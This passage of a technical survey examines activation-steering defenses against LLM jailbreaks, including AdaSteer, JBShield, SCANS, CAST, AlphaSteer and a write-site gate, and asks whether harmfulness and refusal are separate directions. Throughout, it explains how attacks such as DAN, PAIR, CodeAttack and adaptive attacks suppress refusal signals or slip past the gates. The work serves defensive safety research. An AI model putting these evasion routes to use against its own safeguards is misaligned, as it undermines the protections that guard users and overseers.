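| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.4 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 |
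| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 89.9 / 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |

AdaSteer caused far fewer refusals of benign prompts than always-on steering did, so its readings help separate benign prompts from harmful ones. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which Zhao and colleagues had reported almost no over-refusal, it led the model to refuse about a third of the benign variants. The two results are compatible, because the benign prompts were harder and the fitted coefficients were different, but they suggest that XSTest and OKTest understate over-refusal. On the much larger Llama 4 Scout, AdaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts from 18.0% to 73.6% and lowered the share of benign prompts answered from 98.6% to 84.2%.

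AdaSteer lowered Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by almost 12 points, the largest drop among the four models. Mistral otherwise looks like the best case in the table, with 96% of benign variants spared.

Mistral was also the exception in the refitted coefficients. Its refusal rule had a positive slope, while the other three models had the negative slope that the Rejection Law predicts. Mistral's fitted rule therefore steers harder as the projection rises, like the original gate. A designer can't assume that the law holds in every model, or that a rule fitted this way will resist suppression.

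### JBShield: testing for a vector and then adding it

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, started from a different account of how jailbreaks work. In their view, a model still registers a jailbreak prompt as harmful, but the prompt also introduces a second signal that pushes the model to comply. They call the two signals the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept. The defense works as follows:

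1. It derives a toxic vector from the differences between the activations of harmful and benign prompts, and a jailbreak vector from the differences between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. Thirty prompts of each kind are enough.
2. For a new prompt, it subtracts the average benign activation and takes the cosine similarity of the result with the toxic vector. It also subtracts the average harmful activation and compares that result with the jailbreak vector. Each test uses the layer where the two kinds of prompt differ most.
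3. It flags the prompt only if both similarities reach their thresholds.
4. If it flags the prompt, it adds the toxic vector at the toxic layer and subtracts the jailbreak vector at the jailbreak layer. The amount of toxic vector equals the gap between the average projections of harmful and benign prompts.

The toxic half of JBShield closely matches the shared-direction case, since JBShield adds the same vector it tested for, at the same layer. The defense makes its two changes only when both tests pass, so an attack that lowers the toxic similarity below its threshold prevents both, even if the jailbreak signal is strong.

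The match is less certain for native refusal, because suppressing the toxic vector ends native refusal only if that vector is a refusal vector. Zhang and colleagues found the words in each model's vocabulary that best matched the vector. In Llama-2 7B they were "Sorry" and "cannot", which are typical of refusals. In Mistral 7B they included "caution" and "warning", which relate more to danger. So the vector may be more closely tied to native refusal in Llama-2 7B than in Mistral 7B.

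An attacker has less to exploit if jailbreaks leave the toxic signal intact, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In Mistral, the toxic vector computed from GCG prompts again matched words like "caution", but the one computed from Base64-encoded prompts matched "decode" and "base". At least one attack, Arditi and colleagues' adversarial suffix, does suppress a closely related signal.

The toxic test sometimes reacts to the jailbreak text around a request too. Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each of 850 AutoDAN prompts with a benign one. The test still detected the toxic concept in 692 of the modified prompts on Mistral 7B and 686 on Vicuna 13B, but in only 23 on Llama-2 7B.

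Across five models and nine attacks, JBShield detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 95% and reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The attack success rate was 12% without the toxic addition and 13% without the jailbreak subtraction, so both halves of the intervention contributed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks designed to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept. Averaged across models, two of them succeeded about 4% of the time and the third less than 1%. The highest rate on any model was 18%, on Vicuna 7B. These results were encouraging for a design with a shared vector, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) later broke the defense with a stronger adaptive attack and proposed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification.

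### SCANS: a separate test with a two-way push

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024), a method for reducing over-refusal, resembles these designs, but its test doesn't use the direction it steers. It steers with the usual difference-of-means refusal vector. To test a prompt, it appends an agreeable word such as "Sure" and measures how the activation changes between the end of the prompt and the end of the added word. It then compares this change with the average change for harmful prompts. Suppressing the refusal direction therefore wouldn't necessarily make the test fail, although the measured change might still be related to that direction.

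When SCANS classifies a prompt as benign, it subtracts the refusal vector, whereas an ordinary gate would do nothing. This subtraction is why SCANS reduces over-refusal so well. Llama-2 7B refused 58.0% of XSTest's safe prompts without it and 9.2% with it. But the subtraction also makes mistakes about harmful prompts more serious. In the worked example, if an ordinary gate misclassified a harmful prompt with a projection of 6, the model would still refuse natively. If the defense instead subtracted 5, the projection would fall to 1 and the model would answer.

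Cao and colleagues' own measurements show the effect without any attack. Before they added SCANS, Llama-2 7B refused all of XSTest's unsafe prompts. With SCANS, it refused 93.5% of them at a similarity threshold of 0.75 and only 71.0% at 0.80.

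## Do models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions?

A separate harmfulness gate helps only if the model has a harmfulness signal that remains detectable when an attack suppresses refusal. There is good evidence that many models have distinguishable signals for harmfulness and refusal, but how well separated they are depends on the model, the layer and the attack. A designer who takes the condition vector from the wrong token can also get the refusal direction instead of the harmfulness direction.

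### Two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built AdaSteer, make the main case for two directions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that removing the template tokens that normally follow a request made models refuse harmful requests much less often. The request hadn't changed, so some of the refusal apparently forms at the template tokens.

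They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. Activations at both positions can depend on the entire request.

This comparison requires requests that the model handled wrongly. If the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one, harmfulness and refusal would always occur together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore collected harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, all without jailbreak wording. They then checked whether each mistake was closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or to the cluster of answered harmless ones.

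| Request | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. They also examined the neighboring tokens, and only the last request token showed the harmfulness pattern in every model.

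*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that clustering alone does not rule out another explanation. By the end of the prompt, the model might represent a harmful request that it goes on to answer as harmless. The activations at both positions would then represent harmfulness, with more errors at the later position.

### The reply-inversion experiment

Zhao, Huang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference in mean activations at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering couldn't distinguish the two.

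The researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful would lead to a word of agreement. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A vector that makes the request seem more harmful should push the answer toward "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal words should push it toward "No".

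| Request | Answer without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The first row is the strongest evidence for separation. Both vectors cause refusal in ordinary use but led to opposite answers here, so the harmfulness direction must do more than promote refusal words. In the second row, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No" for a request like building a bomb. This is unlikely to have made the request seem safe, so the direction probably promoted the word "No" itself.

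That effect also limits the experiment, because if the refusal direction promotes "No", it could hide a change in the model's judgment of the harmless request. The results show that the harmfulness direction represents more than refusal, but they are weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harmfulness.

The finding holds better in some models than in others. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers by steering along a harm direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, a first attempt reversed 23%, but a second, which used vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison, reversed none and moved the answers slightly toward "safe".

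### Latent Guard

Zhao, Huang and colleagues turned the clusters into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which cluster its activation is closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard was 75% accurate on persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. They also tested adversarial suffixes and prompt templates, and Latent Guard performed comparably to or better than Llama Guard 3 across the jailbreak methods.

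Latent Guard was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. In a gated defense, a gate that reads the last template token would tend to trigger refusal steering on harmless requests the model was already going to refuse, and not on harmful requests it was going to answer, repeating the model's mistakes. A gate that reads the last request token has a better chance of correcting them.

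Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. But harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, so a condition vector built from weapons requests might miss fraud. The jailbreaks in the comparison targeted the model's refusal, not Latent Guard, so the 75% is a result against fixed attacks.

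### Measurements in other models

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer before using them in a training method that ties the two together. It computed each direction from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most closely aligned around layer 12, where they nearly shared an axis, and were almost perpendicular around layer 27 of 32.

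So a designer who takes the defense's two vectors from different token positions may still get similar directions. If both vectors come from layer 12 of this model, they partly share a direction. Qwen2.5 7B had no such peak in the middle layers.

Chua and colleagues also computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. At layer 27, near the end of Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions from the answers had a cosine similarity of 0.27. In Qwen it was 0.69, so a defense that monitors Qwen's answers instead of its prompts would have much less separation to rely on. They repeated the analysis on Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. At the prompt, Llama and Gemma showed the cleanest separation, and Mistral and Qwen showed the most overlap.

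Two other studies constructed the directions differently. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) used prompts in six languages to study Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They computed the harm direction from the prompts, as the difference in activations between harmful requests and matched benign ones. They computed the refusal direction at the point where the model reached its verdict, as the difference between refused and answered cases. Reblitz-Richardson compared harmfulness and refusal at several positions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

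| Source | Model | Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Huang and colleagues | Llama 2 | Last request token and last prompt token | About 0.1 |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Last request token and a template token after it | 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | Prompt and verdict | At most 0.10 in absolute value at any layer |
| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | Last request token and a later refusal reading | 0.16 |
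| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | Both within the written reasoning | 0.49 |
| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | Both at the last request token | 0.977 |

The last three rows come from the same model. The cosine of 0.977 arose because the two directions were computed from overlapping sets of examples at the same token, so they were almost certain to be similar. A cosine means little without the token position, the layer and the examples used to compute each vector.

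#### How refusal depends on harmfulness

Two directions can be far apart even when the model computes one from the other. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless, by copying part of the activation from one request into the run on the other to measure how much that part contributes to refusal. Copying only the harm direction reproduced about 33% of the full effect on refusal in OLMo 3 7B, 38% in Qwen2.5 7B and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B.

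Llama was also an exception in that its refusal seems to depend on moral content more broadly. Copying a broader set of moral features raised the share to 85% in Llama, while in OLMo it affected refusal no more than copying the harm direction alone. The Qwen result, from only 19 pairs, fell in between and was inconclusive. This test wasn't run on GPT-OSS, so the only evidence for that model is the cosines.

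The earlier table of worked examples is based on the assumption that suppressing harmfulness alone would leave native refusal intact. These results suggest that this may not always hold. If the model computes refusal partly from harmfulness, a prompt that lowers the harmfulness signal early enough could both shut a separate gate and weaken native refusal.

### Which signals do jailbreaks suppress?

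Chua and colleagues measured both projections on successful jailbreaks of three kinds. DAN tells the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, PAIR rewords the request to change how it comes across, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27. Its last two columns show what those results would imply for a gate on each direction, although Chua and colleagues didn't build these gates.

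| Attack | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | Gate on refusal | Gate on harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | High | Suppressed | Likely shut | Likely open |
| PAIR (rewording) | Below the benign level | High | Likely open | Likely shut |
| CodeAttack (code) | Near the benign level | Near the benign level | Likely shut | Likely shut |

Separate-direction designs are meant for jailbreaks like DAN, which suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal available to a gate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in some of their jailbreaks, where the refusal signal fell below zero while the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

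PAIR shows the reverse pattern, so a gate on the refusal direction would work better than one on the harmfulness direction. PAIR also complicates the argument that native refusal depends on a high refusal projection, because the model answered these prompts despite their high projection. The projection may have fallen just enough to prevent refusal while remaining high relative to benign prompts. Or refusal may require something else that PAIR removes, which would fit the evidence that models use harmfulness to compute refusal. In that case, a gate might open on a PAIR prompt, but adding the vector might still not make the model refuse.

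CodeAttack would evade both gates. Moving the harmfulness gate to another layer wouldn't help, because Chua and colleagues found almost no harmfulness projection for CodeAttack at the prompt in any layer of Llama. On Qwen2.5 7B, CodeAttack also looked benign, but DAN and PAIR kept moderate to high projections on both directions. The division into three patterns may therefore be specific to Llama.

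Once the model started to answer, the harmfulness projections for DAN and PAIR recovered to about the level of ordinary harmful answers in both models, and those for CodeAttack recovered partway. The refusal signal for DAN and PAIR also returned, but Chua and colleagues think it came too late to change an answer already under way.

#### Attacks spread over a conversation

In a multi-turn attack, each message may look fairly innocent while the harm builds up over the conversation. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used three automated attack systems against Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Harmful and benign conversations became easier to tell apart in later turns, mainly in the middle and late layers. The separation was clearest when the model had the full conversation, and generally worse when it had only the current message.

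The study used a direction computed from successful and failed attacks as a stand-in for refusal, and the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with it. This is consistent with attacks that succeed without hiding harmfulness. But the later messages may have been more explicit, and the study didn't test whether either direction caused the model's behavior.

The harmfulness directions from the three attack systems had low to moderate cosine similarity with one another, and one was close to perpendicular to the other two. A gate's condition vector computed from one kind of conversation may therefore work poorly on another, even when the harmfulness signal is strong.

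### Signals that persist when refusal fails

Liu, He and colleagues (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026) looked for surviving harmfulness signals without assuming they lie along one direction. At each layer, they trained a small neural network to distinguish harmful from benign prompts using the last token's activation. These probes can combine an activation's entries in ways that a single projection can't.

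When Liu and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in role-play and similar framing, the model's refusals fell by 41%, while the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes flagged 91.1% of 5,000 jailbreak prompts. The researchers describe this as a gap between recognition and enforcement, in which the activations still contain information related to harm but the model doesn't act on it.

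This is consistent with the CodeAttack result. A prompt can have almost no projection on one harmfulness direction and still differ from benign prompts along other directions, and a probe can detect that difference. A gate that uses more than one direction might therefore catch attacks that a single condition vector misses.

Still, it's unclear how much of what the probes detect is harmfulness. Liu and colleagues trained them on 1,000 sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe image descriptions and 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home. They matched the structure of the two sets, but a probe could still learn to flag anything that doesn't resemble a home scene, including a long jailbreak prompt. In Qwen3 4B, the probes separated the training categories well at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so vocabulary may explain part of their success. On a more varied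 set of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, the combined detector's accuracy was about 84%.

### Sharing a direction by accident

The standard way to find a refusal direction is to take the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, measured at the end of the prompt. This is also an obvious way to find a harmfulness direction, since the two sets differ in harmfulness. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applied this method to 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts at the last token and called the result the refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used both names for the same kind of vector. Someone who follows one paper's method to find the condition vector and another's to find the refusal vector could build a defense that uses the same direction for both without realizing it.

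A small example shows why the token matters. Suppose harmfulness and refusal lie along two perpendicular directions, u and w. If the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, the difference between the two averages contains both signals:

difference of means = a · u + b · w

Here a and b are the strengths of the harmfulness and refusal signals at a given token. Suppose a = 4 and b = 1 at the last request token, and a = 1 and b = 4 at the last template token. A condition vector from the template token then has a cosine of 4/√17 ≈ 0.97 with the refusal direction, regardless of its label. A condition vector from the request token has a cosine of 1/√17 ≈ 0.24.

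In this example, an attack removes the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal unchanged. The table gives a typical harmful prompt's projection on each condition vector, relative to the average for harmless prompts.

| Source of the condition vector | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Last template token | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| Last request token | 4.12 | 3.88 |

The gate at the template token loses 94% of its signal, and the gate at the request token loses 6%. Both designers used the same prompts and the same subtraction.

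JBShield's toxic vector may have this problem in Llama-2 7B, where it matched typical refusal words.

Moving to the last request token reduces the overlap but may not remove it, as in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A designer can also choose prompts that differ in harmfulness but not in the model's response. AdaSteer does this for its harmfulness direction by using only prompts that the model answered. In the example, the refusal terms then cancel, leaving a · u. But a well-trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests, so suitable prompts are scarce, and the harmful requests it does answer may be unusual in other ways.

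A useful check is to score the model's mistakes, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues did. If harmful requests that the model answered score low and harmless requests that it refused score high, the condition vector is mostly tracking refusal.

### What cosines and probes can't show

A low cosine does rule out one kind of failure. Return to the worked example, in which a harmful prompt has a projection of 6 on each direction and the separate gate opens above 3. Suppose an attack moves the activation by 4, straight back along the refusal direction. The harmfulness projection then falls by 4 times the cosine:

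| Cosine between the directions | Harmfulness projection after the attack | Separate gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.6 | Open |
| 0.49 | 4.0 | Open |
| 0.977 | 2.1 | Shut |

But an attack needn't move the activation straight along one direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, a move of length 5.7 lowers both projections by 4, compared with a move of length 4 to lower just one of them by that much. These lengths don't measure an attacker's effort, because attackers choose only the words and the model computes the activations. They do show that perpendicular directions offer little protection by themselves. Protection depends on whether any prompts lower both projections and still get a useful answer, and CodeAttack shows that some do.

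A cosine also has to be compared with a baseline, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson puts the typical cosine between two unrelated directions at 0.012, so a value of 0.1 is small but well above chance. The baseline is higher at the template token where the model determines its response, because activations there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Two unrelated directions within those dimensions can easily have a cosine of 0.4.

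Directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other in later layers, which a cosine at one layer doesn't show. Kompella and Mahajan found a clear case in Sarvam-30B, where the harm and refusal directions had almost no overlap. Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, raised the probability of refusal words for only about two layers. When they added it again for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the benign ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals about 13% of the time.

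Adding their refusal direction, by contrast, caused a refusal in at most one of five cases. A vector can be a good marker of refusal without being good at inducing it, so a low cosine similarity between the harm direction and this vector doesn't show that the harm direction is separate from whatever produces refusal.

Probes have a similar limitation. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it or that an attacker would have trouble removing it. Liu and colleagues make the first point, and their adaptive attacks illustrate the second. Their search for prompts that would fool a single-layer probe succeeded every time, but it succeeded at most 58% of the time against a detector that combined several layers, apparently because changes that lowered the harmfulness score in one layer often raised it in another. The search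 aimed only to get past the detector, so these rates don't measure how often the model would then give a harmful answer.

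## How do defenses separate the trigger from the refusal vector?

Designers can choose where a gate's two vectors come from, though they can't guarantee that the gate will survive an attack. They can take the vectors from different token positions or layers, or compute them from different contrast data, the two sets of examples whose activations they compare. For example, one vector could come from refusing and complying replies to the same request, which differ mainly in refusal. Designers can also restrict a vector to a subspace, such as the directions in which benign prompts produce little activation.

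The table compares CAST (the gated method of Lee and colleagues), AlphaSteer (Sheng and colleagues), and the gate in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, called the write-site gate below.

| | CAST | AlphaSteer | Write-site gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the trigger | Harmful and harmless prompts | Malicious and benign prompts | Harmful prompts and safe ones with alarming wording |
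| Data for the refusal vector | Refusing and complying replies | Malicious prompts the model refused and ones it answered | Harmful prompts and everyday instructions |
| Token position | Whole prompt for the trigger, start of the reply for the refusal vector | Last prompt token for both | Average over the prompt for both |
| Layer | Trigger early, steering later | Same layers for both | One layer triggers, and several steer, including that one |
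| Subspace | No restriction | Trigger limited to directions that benign activations barely use | No restriction |

### CAST: different data, tokens and layers

CAST uses this version of the general formula for gated steering:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The term proj_c h is the part of the activation along the condition vector c, and α is the steering strength. The gate f is 1 if the cosine similarity (sim) is on the chosen side of a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

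With c = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 3) has the projection (2.88, 3.84) along c. The cosine similarity between the activation and its projection is 0.96, the same as between the activation and c. But comparing an activation with its projection loses the sign, so (−4, −3) also scores 0.96. In practice, Lee and colleagues squeeze each entry of the projection to between −1 and 1 before the comparison, which they found gave more predictable behavior.

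They built and used the two vectors as follows:

1. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, 4,050 in all, and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They computed a separate vector for each layer from the activations over the whole prompt.
2. For the refusal vector, they combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical refusing and complying openings, which gave 10,000 pairs. They averaged only over the tokens of the opening. Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so the content of the request largely cancels.
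3. A grid search tried combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction for the condition. It kept the one with the best F1 score on the training prompts, a measure that penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. They chose the steering layers and strength by hand.
4. In use, CAST checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt.

Checking only once adds little computation, but it means CAST can't use anything that appears later. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal for some jailbreaks returned once the model began to answer, and CAST would miss the returning signal.

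The best comparison direction (above or below the threshold) varied across the seven models. In three of them, including Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opens when the similarity to the condition vector is below the threshold, so an attacker would have to raise the similarity to shut it.

The next table shows where CAST reads the harmfulness condition and where it steers. Lee and colleagues tested each model on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they hadn't used for training. The last two columns give refusal rates without steering and with CAST.

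| Model | Total layers | Reads at | Steers at | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 24 | 8 | 10–20 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 63 | 7 | 36–61 | 80.7% → 86.7% | 3.0% → 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 32 | 8 | 15–31 | 25.8% → 83.3% | 2.4% → 3.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 32 | 7 | 15 and 17–24 | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
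| OLMo SFT 7B | 32 | 8 | 12–15, then every second layer to 28 | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 32 | 2 | Every second layer from 10 to 28 | 35.8% → 88.2% | 0.2% → 6.8% |
| Danube 3 4B | 24 | 15 | 17–22 | 46.2% → 69.8% | 0.6% → 1.8% |

Lee and colleagues also built conditions for single topics, such as hate speech and health advice. Including these, 20 of their 22 condition checks were at layers 2 to 8. But Lee and colleagues generally searched only the first half of each model, so this doesn't show that early layers are best. Danube is an exception, because CAST reads it at layer 15 of 24.

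Danube's lower refusal rate is only partly due to the trigger. When Lee and colleagues added the refusal vector to every prompt, Danube refused only 77.1% of the harmful ones, so a perfect trigger would probably not have done much better than that.

#### What the gap between layers can do

Reading early and steering late doesn't by itself protect the gate, because a changed prompt changes the activations at every layer. The separation helps if the attack suppresses something that forms after the gate has run. In Llama 3.1 8B, Epifantsev and colleagues found that the probability of a refusal built up from about layer 11. Hermes 2 Pro and NeuralDaredevil derive from the closely related Llama 3 8B. If they build refusal at a similar depth, a check at layer 7 or 8 runs before most of that buildup.

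Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused only 19.3% of harmful prompts, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts contains much less refusal than it would in a model that refuses nearly all of them. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 80.7%, so its condition vector is more likely to include some of the refusal signal.

The topic conditions are further evidence that a trigger doesn't have to track refusal. Lee and colleagues rewrote ordinary instructions to concern sex, law, hate speech, crime or health, and built a condition vector for each topic. They could make a model refuse legal questions, or reverse the comparison and make it refuse everything except health questions. There is no obvious reason for a vector that detects legal questions to lie along the refusal direction, yet it can trigger the same refusal vector. Rules that confined a model to one topic worked better when that topic was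 clearly different from the others, as hate speech was compared with legal opinions.

#### The model with its refusal direction removed

NeuralDaredevil is an unusual test case because its developer removed the refusal direction from the model's weights, following Arditi and colleagues, and then trained the model further to recover lost performance. It refused 25.8% of harmful prompts without steering and 83.3% with CAST, which added almost no refusals of harmless prompts.

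After most of the refusals had disappeared, layer 8 still contained enough information to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The later layers also still responded to an added refusal vector. When Lee and colleagues added the vector on every prompt, the model refused 99.1% of the harmful ones.

This makes it unlikely that the trigger relied entirely on the removed direction, but it doesn't show that the condition and refusal vectors are independent. Lee and colleagues computed both vectors from the edited model and didn't report the cosine between them. The later training may have restored part of the removed direction, and the model may have had other refusal directions, like those in the cones Wollschläger and colleagues found.

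The test also used ordinary harmful requests that nobody had rewritten to avoid the gate. The weight edit weakened refusal but left the harmful words in place, so the early layers could still detect them. An attacker who changes those words could weaken the harmfulness and refusal signals together.

#### When the contrast data are too narrow

A trigger that is separate from the refusal vector can still fire on harmless prompts. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all three models scored zero on two sets of math problems. Without steering, the models solved 44–67% of the harder set and 79–96% of the easier one. Sheng and colleagues attribute the failure to CAST's trigger condition, which classified math problems as malicious and caused refusals.

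The three models still answered 76–94% of the safe questions that sound alarming in XSTest, so that test wouldn't have revealed the problem. A condition vector learned from harmful prompts and general instructions may partly measure how much a prompt resembles general instructions. Math problems are harmless but don't closely resemble those instructions.

### AlphaSteer: a trigger in the space benign prompts don't use

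Sheng and colleagues designed AlphaSteer to leave benign prompts alone without a hand-set threshold. It uses a null space, which is the set of directions on which every activation in a given collection has a projection of zero. The method has six steps:

1. Compute the refusal vector r. They ran 720 malicious prompts, separated the ones the model refused from the ones it answered, and subtracted the answered average from the refused average.
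2. Record the activation at the last token of 14,000 benign prompts, and put these activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H.
3. Find the null space. They decomposed H Hᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) equal to the sum of the squared benign projections on it. Few of these numbers are exactly zero, so they treated the smallest ones as zero.
4. Build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space. For a benign activation, Ph is close to zero.
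5. Fit a second matrix M so that MPh is close to r for 2,000 malicious prompts, half of them from a collection of jailbreaks. A penalty on large entries limits overfitting.
6. At the chosen middle layers, replace h with h′ = h + λMPh, where λ is the steering strength.

Suppose activations have two entries and every benign activation has zero in the second, like (5, 0) or (3, 0). P then keeps the second entry and sets the first to zero. If a malicious activation h is (4, 2) and the refusal vector is (3, 4), Ph is (0, 2), and M has to turn (0, 2) into (3, 4). With λ at 1, the malicious activation moves to (7, 6). The benign activations don't move, because P turns them into (0, 0) and M then adds nothing.

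There is no explicit gate in the formula, but the trigger is easy to find. Because step 5 uses the same target r for every malicious prompt, the fitted matrices reduce to one vector of weights, w, and the refusal vector:

MPh = (w · h) r

AlphaSteer therefore fits the general formula for gated steering. The score is w · h, the gate leaves it unchanged, and the refusal vector is r. In the example, w is (0, 0.5). The activation (4, 2) scores 1 and receives the whole refusal vector, (4, 1) scores 0.5 and receives half, and (5, 0) scores 0 and receives none. A negative score would push the activation away from refusal.

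Sheng and colleagues found that the added vector was much shorter for benign prompts than for malicious ones, and they chose the layers where this difference was clearest. The vector's length therefore acts as a gate.

An attacker only has to lower the single number w · h, without making the prompt look benign in all of the null space's many dimensions. The steering weakens as w · h falls and disappears when it reaches zero.

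Whether the same drop also ends native refusal depends on the overlap between w and r, which the null-space restriction doesn't determine. In the example, their cosine is 0.8. If the refusal vector were (5, 0), the cosine would be 0 and the method would work equally well. Sheng and colleagues don't report the cosine. The fitting data probably reduce the overlap, because w must score jailbreaks highly, including any that the model answers, and a vector that tracked only refusal would do badly on those. But both vectors come from the last prompt token, where the refusal signal is strong, so some overlap is likely.

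AlphaSteer met its goal of sparing benign prompts. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The math scores come from 100 randomly chosen problems in each set.

| Test | No steering | AlphaSteer | CAST | Refusal vector on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe questions answered (XSTest) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 4.0% |
| Competition math (MATH) | 45% | 46% | 0% | 37% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 81% | 84% | 0% | 65% |

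On Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the average score over these tests and a general instruction test fell by less than 2 percentage points. AlphaSteer left math almost unaffected even though its benign training data had no dedicated math set, only general instructions and requests from a dataset about when models should decline.

### The write-site gate: a probe triggers and a mean difference steers

Each layer of a model computes an output and adds it to the residual stream, a running sum. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* calls this output, before it is added, the write site. The paper studies the write site in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and several models that don't rely on attention alone. Its main example is Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention.

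The gate uses two different vectors from the write site:

- The trigger is a linear probe on the average prompt activation. The researchers trained it to separate harmful prompts from safe prompts that sound alarming. It runs once, and the gate opens if the estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.5.
- The refusal vector is the difference between the mean activations on harmful prompts and on everyday instructions. If the gate opens, the defense adds this vector at several layers for the whole answer.

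The trigger depended heavily on its training data. In Falcon-Mamba, a first version of the probe, trained only on plain prompts, fired on 78% of safe prompts placed inside a jailbreak template. In Llama and Mistral, it fired on all of them, because in each model it had learned to detect the template. Adding safe prompts in templates to the training data reduced the rate to zero in all three models, and the probe still caught every harmful prompt in a template.

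Most of the separation between the trigger and refusal vectors comes from the data and the method. Both vectors come from the same site and tokens, and both contrast harmful prompts with safe ones. The cosine between them is not reported, so they may still overlap.

#### Where to estimate the refusal vector

To find out what made the refusal vector work, the researchers kept the detector and steering strength fixed and varied where they estimated the vector and where they added it. The table shows the success rate of a jailbreak that dictates the opening of the answer. Without a defense, it succeeded 98% of the time on both models.

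| Vector estimated in | Vector added to | Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
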